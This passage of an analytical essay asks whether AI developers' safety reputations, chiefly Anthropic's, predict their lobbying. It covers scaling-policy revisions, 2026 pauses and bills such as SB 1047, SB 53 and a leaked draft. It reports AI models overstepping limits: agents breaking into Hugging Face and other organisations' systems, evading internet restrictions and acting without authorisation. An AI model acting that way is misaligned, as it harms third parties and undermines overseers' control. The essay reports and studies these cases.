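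| Principled companies lobby fairly | Others lobby fairly | Fair lobbying if *p* = 25% | If *p* = 50% | If *p* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 52.5% | 55% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 47.5% | 45% | 40% |

The bottom row shows what we would see if doing good made people feel entitled to do wrong, or if sincere people fought harder for laws that happened to benefit them. The top row probably overstates how well conduct in one area predicts conduct in another, because its gap of 40 percentage points is much wider than the gap of about 23 points between honest and dishonest children in the illustration above.

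Whether a gain of ten points matters depends on the decision. Suppose that checking a developer's claim about a bill would take $10,000 of a senator's staff time, and that acting on a misleading claim would do $100,000 of harm. She should check unless the claim is at least 90 per cent likely to be fair, so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent doesn't change her decision. Even if she were certain that the company was principled, the likelihood would be only 80 per cent (the top row), so she should still check. But a customer choosing between two otherwise identical suppliers has a reason to prefer the one they expect to be more honest, however small the difference.

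### When trust should transfer further

The evidence suggests that conduct in one area better predicts conduct in another when the same people make both kinds of decision. The Ashley Madison study compared individuals' conduct in different parts of their lives, whereas a responsibility rating for a large company combines the work of people who may never have met. A charity manager's generosity is almost no evidence of how the tax department behaves. In this respect, good conduct is more likely to carry over at a developer whose founders still decide on both its releases and its policy than at the average company in these studies.

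Incentives also affect whether good conduct carries over. Children behaved similarly on two exams with an answer key partly because the temptation was the same. Careful testing protects a developer from a disaster that could ruin it, but honest testimony may lose it a favourable law. A safety decision best predicts how a company will lobby when it required the same kind of sacrifice, for example when the company gave up an advantage that its rivals then took.

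A company's character affects its conduct most in private. When everyone can see what a company says to legislators, even an unprincipled one has reason to be honest, so we have less need to guess at its character. But most of the safety choices that outsiders know about are public, and good conduct in public is a poor guide to conduct in private.

An AI safety reputation is in some ways better evidence of a company's other conduct than a responsibility rating, and in some ways worse. A KLD score combined dozens of indicators, on subjects from pension funds to pollution, so a company could score well while caring little about almost any one of them. A safety reputation concerns a single subject, so its meaning is clearer, but it is less directly relevant to lobbying or prices. Signing the Roundtable's statement was also nearly free, whereas holding back a finished model can be very expensive.

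A developer that publishes long reports on its tests gives outsiders more reason to call it careful, much as companies that disclosed more got better ratings from commercial agencies. Those ratings covered thousands of companies, so researchers could compare them with records of violations and emissions, and they found that the ratings tracked neither. Five developers are too few for that kind of comparison, so the only way to find out how far trust in one of them should extend is to examine its own conduct.

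## Whether safety commitments have held under pressure

Anthropic earned its reputation through safety work, so an examination of its conduct naturally starts with its safety promises. If a company drops these promises when they become expensive, outsiders have little reason to expect it to behave better when it lobbies or sets prices.

### When it pays to keep a promise

Even a company without principles may keep a promise if breaking it would cost it people's trust. Suppose that being trusted is worth *R* a year to a developer, and that it values next year's income at a fraction *d* of this year's. If it breaks a promise and loses that trust for good, it gives up *dR* next year, *d*²*R* the year after, and so on. A developer that cares only about its payoff will therefore keep the promise as long as its one-time gain from breaking it, *G*, satisfies

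*G* ≤ *dR* / (1 − *d*).

If *R* is $10 billion and *d* is 0.9, the developer keeps its word unless it can gain more than $90 billion by breaking it. If *d* is 0.5, that threshold falls to $10 billion.

The value of *d* depends on how patient the company is and how likely it is to need anyone's trust next year. A developer has a low *d* if it is close to bankruptcy, or if it expects to build a system so powerful that it can stop worrying about its customers' opinion. In the second case, it also expects an enormous *G*. Reputation therefore restrains a company least when it thinks a decisive advantage is within reach, which is also when the public would most want it to keep a promise to stop.

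The formula assumes that everyone notices the breach and nobody forgives it. If the company has a respectable excuse and loses only 30 per cent of its trust, the limit in the first example falls from $90 billion to $27 billion. If its rivals have all broken similar promises, its customers have no better alternative, and it may lose almost nothing.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which borrow from the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models needed higher levels. In this first version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's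 interest in such policies, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

The commitment always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that exception widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

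Anthropic also relaxed some of its more detailed commitments. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and the few employees capable of theft made little difference. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company relaxed a standard because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient when the change comes in the same month that the company has to meet it.

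The company's record of following the rules in force was better. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set of tests wasn't designed to show the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses posed minimal danger. Outsiders would probably never have discovered them, so the admission counts in Anthropic's favour. The company then doubled the permitted interval between tests to six months.

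The cases became harder as Claude improved. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

### Version 3.0

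Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause. It still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
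- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

One careless rival close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both promises. If four rivals were close behind, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being careful enough, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that at least one was not. The promise to wait when far ahead applies when waiting matters most, but a company that far ahead also has the most to gain from not waiting, and Anthropic itself decides whether it still has that lead.

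Anthropic promised to replace what it removed with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which it grades itself. It also promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it has continued anyway, with outside review in some cases (see "Checking safety claims from outside"). It kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for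 one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company, in a blunter statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

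Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work at enormous cost, so everyone had a reason to decide that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't think his colleagues made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. He also thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. By his account, busy teams across the company cooperated to keep the promise to make Claude resist misuse for biological weapons, but security against hostile states seemed so remote that people felt little urgency about it. He also feared that if Anthropic alone paused on ambiguous evidence, it would look like a false alarm.

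Karnofsky's argument about distorted judgement is serious, but in making it he concedes that commercial pressure affects the people who decide whether a model is dangerous. Removing the penalty makes it easier for them to report a danger honestly, but it also means the company doesn't have to act when they do. Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and given the decision to someone it wouldn't affect, though the company says few outside organisations are ready for even the smaller job of reviewing its reports.

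### Whether Anthropic broke its word

A manufacturer might sell kettles with a lifetime guarantee whose small print lets it change the terms, then withdraw the guarantee before any kettle has failed. It wouldn't have refused any claims, but customers who chose its kettles because of the guarantee would have a legitimate complaint.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises, but says that it still broke them and that people had relied on them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. When someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted the commitment and objected to such "exceedingly lazy takes". He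 also pointed to a promise that by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, it would settle the conditions for halting beyond that level. That appears to be the promise the company dropped in March 2025. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move.

Defenders can reply that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy and to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless. But it didn't use the exception for careless rivals, which would have required it to point to a developer that was crossing a threshold without safeguards, admit publicly that the danger was serious, and lobby for regulation. Anthropic states in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew its promise to pause before it had to keep it. On Hawley's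 account, people who trusted Anthropic to follow its current rules have little to complain about, but those who trusted it to pause relied on a commitment it turned out not to have.

Many critics nevertheless think Anthropic was right to change the policy. Habryka calls the old one unworkable and says the company should never have published it, though he still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but they came to think that dropping the pledge and explaining why was better than keeping it and either falling behind or using the exception. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they point out that it could have added less demanding promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing the most capable models. Competition is a poor explanation for leaving these out, though it may explain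 why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged what the political environment would look like by now. If so, it showed poor foresight, not dishonesty. But poor foresight is still a reason to discount its long-term promises, especially after the earlier dispute over whether it had agreed not to advance the frontier. Ruben Bloom, another critic, says that once the company had advanced the frontier, the scaling policy became the new reason not to worry.

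Revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and loosened others. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause even where no commitment required it, and in the July text, version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of its Risk Reports. But it now has to show the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It said some of the material was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company.

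Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research three times this year. Under the July definition, AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress from accelerating. The company's reasoning is coherent, since the existing trend might continue in that case. But if its own experts need to keep rewriting a threshold as their models approach it, outsiders would struggle to enforce any promise that depends on it.

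Anthropic has done better on its roadmap. By January 2027, it aimed to build an automated system at least as good at defeating its biological-weapons filters as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, nearly three months early. This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results, although a company that chooses its own goals can be expected to meet many of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports another goal, a policy framework on how fast AI should be developed.

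### The promises that the law can enforce

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The company uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and related rules in New York and the European Union. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Calvin criticised the compliance framework for placing no binding limits on Anthropic's own use of its models.

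Keeping the documents separate has an innocent explanation, since Anthropic defines catastrophic risk differently from the statutes. But it probably also means that the company could break a promise in its scaling policy without breaking the law, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about it. With a fine of *F*, the condition for keeping a promise becomes

*G* ≤ *F* + *dR* / (1 − *d*).

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is negligible compared with the billions in the earlier example. The law therefore works mainly by exposing violations, so it still depends on the company caring about its reputation.

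### Other developers' promises

AI developers made two sets of joint promises before most of these revisions. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero. But the study counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it.

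At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Most of the frameworks appeared roughly on time, though xAI published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. But the frameworks committed the companies to rather little. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management and gave them scores between 8 and 35 per cent.

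In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it was honouring them. The commitments were worded loosely enough for both sides to argue their case.

Other developers also made their promises depend on their rivals, some of them before Anthropic's rewrite. Google DeepMind said in its 2024 framework that if its safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep its models below the danger level. A year later it added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether others did the same. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming the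 facts and announcing the change. Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing any model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), all three companies and Anthropic had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, as Anthropic's defenders often point out. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened an exception that could let it relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, and the other two companies added similar exceptions within six months. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, but if the race to the top works because companies copy the leader, they can also copy its exceptions.

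### The AI Safety Index

The Index is the broadest recent comparison of the developers. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using public documents and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators, against absolute standards. Each expert graded only some of the areas and could decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results. The grades for the developers discussed here were:

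| | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D+ |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |

These grades support Anthropic's reputation as the most careful of the five, though its lead over OpenAI is modest. The two got the same poor grade on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

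Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is almost the same if we leave out information sharing. The letter grades in the other five areas average 2.4 for Anthropic and just under 2.0 for OpenAI. How much a company publishes still affects those grades, because the Future of Life Institute couldn't verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful.

The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence. One of its indicators credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another credits them for answering the institute's own survey. Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and panellist Sneha Revanur founded Encode, where Calvin works. But these sympathies would be more likely to lower Anthropic's grade than raise it, which makes its first place more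 convincing. They matter more for the absolute grades, since experts who fear extinction may reasonably set a standard that no company can meet.

The Index also concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice. It bases this on its finding that reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It doesn't name Anthropic here, but it urges the company to reverse its retreat on pausing. The institute doubts companies' safety promises because of how they lobby and sell, which reverses the inference Anthropic's defenders make from its safety reputation to its political and commercial conduct.

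### The pauses of 2026

When the Index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI had recently endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Within five months, both companies had stopped some of their work without such an agreement.

During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded in August by announcing a two-week pause in some of its training, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another agent evaded restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported that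 it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI lost time and sales through these pauses, which is evidence against the theory that no frontier developer can ever accept the losses from stopping. But the pauses are weak evidence about its principles, because even an unprincipled company whose software had just attacked another business would want to stop the attacks, if only to avoid lawsuits and new laws.

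In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said no incident had prompted them, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google and Meta, had reported misbehaviour by its models in tests since July.

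Anthropic moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. An unprincipled developer would be less likely to do all this without an emergency, so it is better evidence of principle than OpenAI's pauses. The slowdown also came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when new shareholders were watching its growth closely. Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, so investors had some warning, which weakens the cynical view that the company waited until it had their money.

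Three things weaken the evidence. Anthropic had kept releasing updates to its leading models in the preceding months. OpenAI had also recently slowed down, so Anthropic risked less by doing the same. Outsiders also cannot verify Anthropic's account of when it had planned to start training.

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks seems short for an extended pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he repeats that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

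The pause also shows that a developer can stop without having promised to, as Karnofsky said it could. But nobody could have required this pause, and nobody outside Anthropic can require it to continue. Amodei has said the company will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. An extension would be stronger evidence than the original announcement, because Anthropic would give up more and receive less praise.

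## The record in lobbying, legislation and elections

A law could give someone outside Anthropic the power to make it stop. Anthropic and its rivals have been telling legislators for years what such a law should contain, so there is a fair amount of evidence about how they behave when others are deciding how much to restrict them.

### What a political position costs

A company gives up little by supporting a rule that it already follows. Suppose a new law would cost a developer *k* and its rivals *K*, and a share *s* of the rivals' loss would reach the developer as extra business. Supporting the law also has a political price, *p*, if powerful people dislike it. A developer that cares only about profit will support the law whenever

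*k* + *p* < *sK*.

If a law requires published safety reports, a developer that already publishes them might spend another $1 million a year on lawyers, while its rivals spend $30 million. If the developer gains a tenth of what its rivals lose, it gains $3 million, so profit alone would explain its support unless political backlash cost it more than $2 million. Its support is evidence of its principles only when compliance and backlash together cost it more than it gains from its rivals' losses. This usually means that the law would hurt it more than its rivals or that someone powerful would punish it for speaking up.

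Outsiders can rarely quantify these, but they can often tell which side is larger. The test is also only about motive, since a law can benefit both the public and the company that lobbies for it.

Much of the recent legislation requires little of the leading developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among state bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, which mainly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the largest developers had already promised to do this.

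### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required much more of developers of the largest models. They would have had to guard against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The company wanted him to drop a proposed state agency and to stop the state from punishing developers for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. It argued that the science was too new for officials to prescribe precautions, and that liability for actual disasters would give developers a better reason to take care.

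Wiener accepted much of this. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek fines only after a harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. He wrote that Congress might in theory be the better place to deal with such risks, but he didn't expect it to act in time.

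OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. In a letter to Wiener, it argued that regulation should be federal and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever their offices were. A year earlier, Altman had told the US Senate that he favored creating an agency to license powerful models. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, with Meta objecting particularly to its effect on developers who publish their models, and Newsom vetoed it.

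Anthropic came closer to supporting SB 1047 than these three rivals, but it also helped remove the part that would have constrained it most. Elon Musk publicly urged California to pass the bill, and his company, xAI, has the worst safety grades of the five. Ranking developers by their enthusiasm for SB 1047 would therefore have put the least careful one first. The cost test may explain this, because xAI was then well behind and had less to lose from a law that slowed the leaders.

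Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill would require large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose their risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, but said that it would have preferred federal rules and that the bill largely formalised what leading developers already did. In the endorsement, Anthropic also argued that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

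In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI didn't oppose SB 53 by name, but it had signed both, so its proposal would have freed it from most new obligations. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it, but that summer the company had set up a political committee in California to back candidates who favoured lighter regulation.

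For Anthropic, *k* was small here. In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that the company argued for a stronger version of the bill and that other people were the obstacle. Those conversations were mostly private, so outsiders can't verify his account. The political consequences are easier to see. The Trump administration wanted states to stop regulating AI, and its AI adviser publicly attacked Anthropic about two weeks after Newsom signed the bill.

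Anthropic's record on New York's RAISE Act is less consistent. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists it among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. But in June 2025, just after the legislature passed a stricter version, co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and that large fines for technical slips could hurt smaller companies. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after amendments reduced the fines and brought it close to SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Anthropic may well have helped at that stage, but Amodei's account leaves out Clark's earlier objection.

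### The moratorium, chips and open models

In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes Amodei calling the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*. He warned that states would be unable to act and that there would be no national policy to fall back on. OpenAI and Google had taken the other side in March, when each filed a formal submission on AI policy asking the White House for federal relief from state laws. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

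Amodei's objection to overriding state law without a federal plan is the best political evidence in Anthropic's favour. Fifty sets of state rules would have burdened Anthropic about as much as its rivals, so it had no obvious competitive reason to defend them, and doing so angered an administration that was also a customer. But Amodei didn't promise to defend state law against every federal replacement, and that became important a year later.

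Anthropic has also argued consistently for limits on selling advanced chips to China. These limits hold back Chinese developers that compete with it, so *sK* is unusually large. But Anthropic depends on Nvidia, which wants to sell to China and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Few executives would say that about a new investor's business merely to handicap a competitor, so his position probably reflects conviction as well as self-interest.

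OpenAI supported export controls in 2025 but, as Mowshowitz mentioned, no longer does. Google, which sells cloud services, complained in its 2025 submission that the rules planned at the time would put too much of the burden on American cloud companies.

Anthropic earns no credit under the test for its position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It sells access to closed models, so restrictions on open ones would cost it almost nothing and could bring it customers. Amodei has warned Congress about the dangers of open models. In 2026 the company told the US government that Alibaba had prompted Claude on a huge scale to extract its abilities and train Alibaba's own models. Some researchers suspect that Anthropic really wants a ban on Chinese open models. Meta also had a commercial interest when it defended open models against SB 1047, because it was giving its own away.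 OpenAI has released some open models but earns its money from closed ones.

### The essay and the leaked bill

Amodei set out his most ambitious political position in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He argued that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were vague, but that Mythos had shown they were now real. He therefore proposed that governments regulate the most powerful models as they regulate aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block or reverse a release that didn't meet high safety standards. He thought even stricter rules might soon be necessary.

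Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay, turning the proposal into recommendations for legislators. The same month, OpenAI issued a blueprint for federal law that also proposed evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports and outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet. By the summer, the two companies were publicly asking for broadly similar things.

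In the autumn Anthropic started showing a draft bill to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy and reported on it on 16 October. The draft would have required developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents and submit to periodic outside evaluation. The table compares it with the June framework, using descriptions of the bill from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

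| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that worsens these | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, or missing or inadequate evaluations | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
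| Who can stop it | An agency or a court (left open) | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Evaluators | Possible licensing, ratings and random assignment | Register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| State law | Congress should override it only with a federal regime as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |

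The bill would also have barred any other federal agency from suspending a model. Critics immediately compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects reactions to the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave Anthropic some credit for a "pretty reasonable" proposal that went further than other frontier developers had. He thought its provisions on auditors' access were better than the FRONTIER Act's. But he thought it was much weaker on emergency shutdowns and gave regulators almost no power to write new rules, which Anthropic had said a year earlier that they should have. He also criticised the lack of licences for auditors. If developers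 can choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Anthropic had warned about this in June.

Calvin, who was angrier, read one provision as stopping states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a dangerous model. On his reading, only the federal government could suspend a model, and it would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent and that nothing milder would prevent it. The court would also weigh the harm to the developer. He concluded that the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, pointed out that the bill was weaker than Anthropic's own framework, as the table indicates, so by the company's June standard it shouldn't have overridden state law.

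Bullock suggested an honest reason for limiting the shutdown power: a president could abuse it against a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry, because the Pentagon had banned it in February. On 12 June, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department issued the order that led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as evidence that the government's approach was immature. Anthropic said that officials were reacting to a narrow way to bypass one model's safeguards and that other models carried the same risk, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed off for nearly three weeks.

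That history helps explain the provision but makes it weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. The government had used such powers against Anthropic more than against any rival, so Anthropic stood to gain most from restricting them. A company that sincerely feared political abuse would have written this provision, but so would one that only wanted to prevent interruptions to its sales.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied for the company, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* goes through his reply point by point. Cimino explained that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. On state law, he said the company still favoured narrow, "even scalpel-like" preemption, and promised clearer language to let states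 set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He defended a demanding standard for blocking models but agreed that it mustn't be so high that nobody could use the power. He also pointed to provisions added since June, such as letting a court halt a model's internal use and requiring reports when a model breaks containment.

His defence of the threshold is weaker than it sounds. He said that the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came from California law. They did, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer has to plan for and report on. The draft used them, with the word "imminent" added, to decide when the government could intervene. A threshold that is reasonable for planning can be too high for intervention, because it stops the government from acting on smaller harms.

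Mowshowitz objects that the July attack on Hugging Face wouldn't have reached the threshold. He is right about the threshold for blocking, but according to Cimino, the draft would have required OpenAI to report the attack.

The draft also fits badly with Amodei's comparison to aircraft. A manufacturer can't carry passengers in a new type of aeroplane until the regulator has certified it. Under Anthropic's bill, a developer could release an AI model unless officials persuaded a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, so a model whose safety was in doubt would stay on sale. The June framework had allowed for a system that worked through the courts, but anyone who had read only the essay would have expected something much stricter.

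### The letter about the hacking incidents

Anthropic's other political embarrassment of 2026 came on 30 July, when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic stressed that it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they had access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, and Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

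On 10 August the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent Anthropic a list of questions. Anthropic replied two weeks later, and on 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. Casar said Anthropic hadn't released the logs he had asked for or fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often models deployed inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits.

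The letter to Congress on Calvin's list described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration mattered, but it couldn't explain an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

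Anthropic's public account then changed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, the company also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

Anthropic's safety reputation should have been a better guide to its political conduct in this case than in any other here, because the subject was safety and the company knew more about it than anyone else. Yet it gave legislators the more comfortable explanation. It may have believed that explanation at the time, since its investigation wasn't finished, but it could have told them the investigation was still under way. In its favour, Anthropic corrected itself publicly within weeks and published the evidence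 that made its earlier account look bad, though a legislator who had acted on the letter at once would still have been misled.

### Lobbyists

Anthropic and OpenAI are small spenders in Washington by the standards of large technology companies, but they are growing fast. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives these figures from federal disclosures:

| | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
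|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $360,000 | $1.6 million |
| OpenAI | $560,000 | $1 million |
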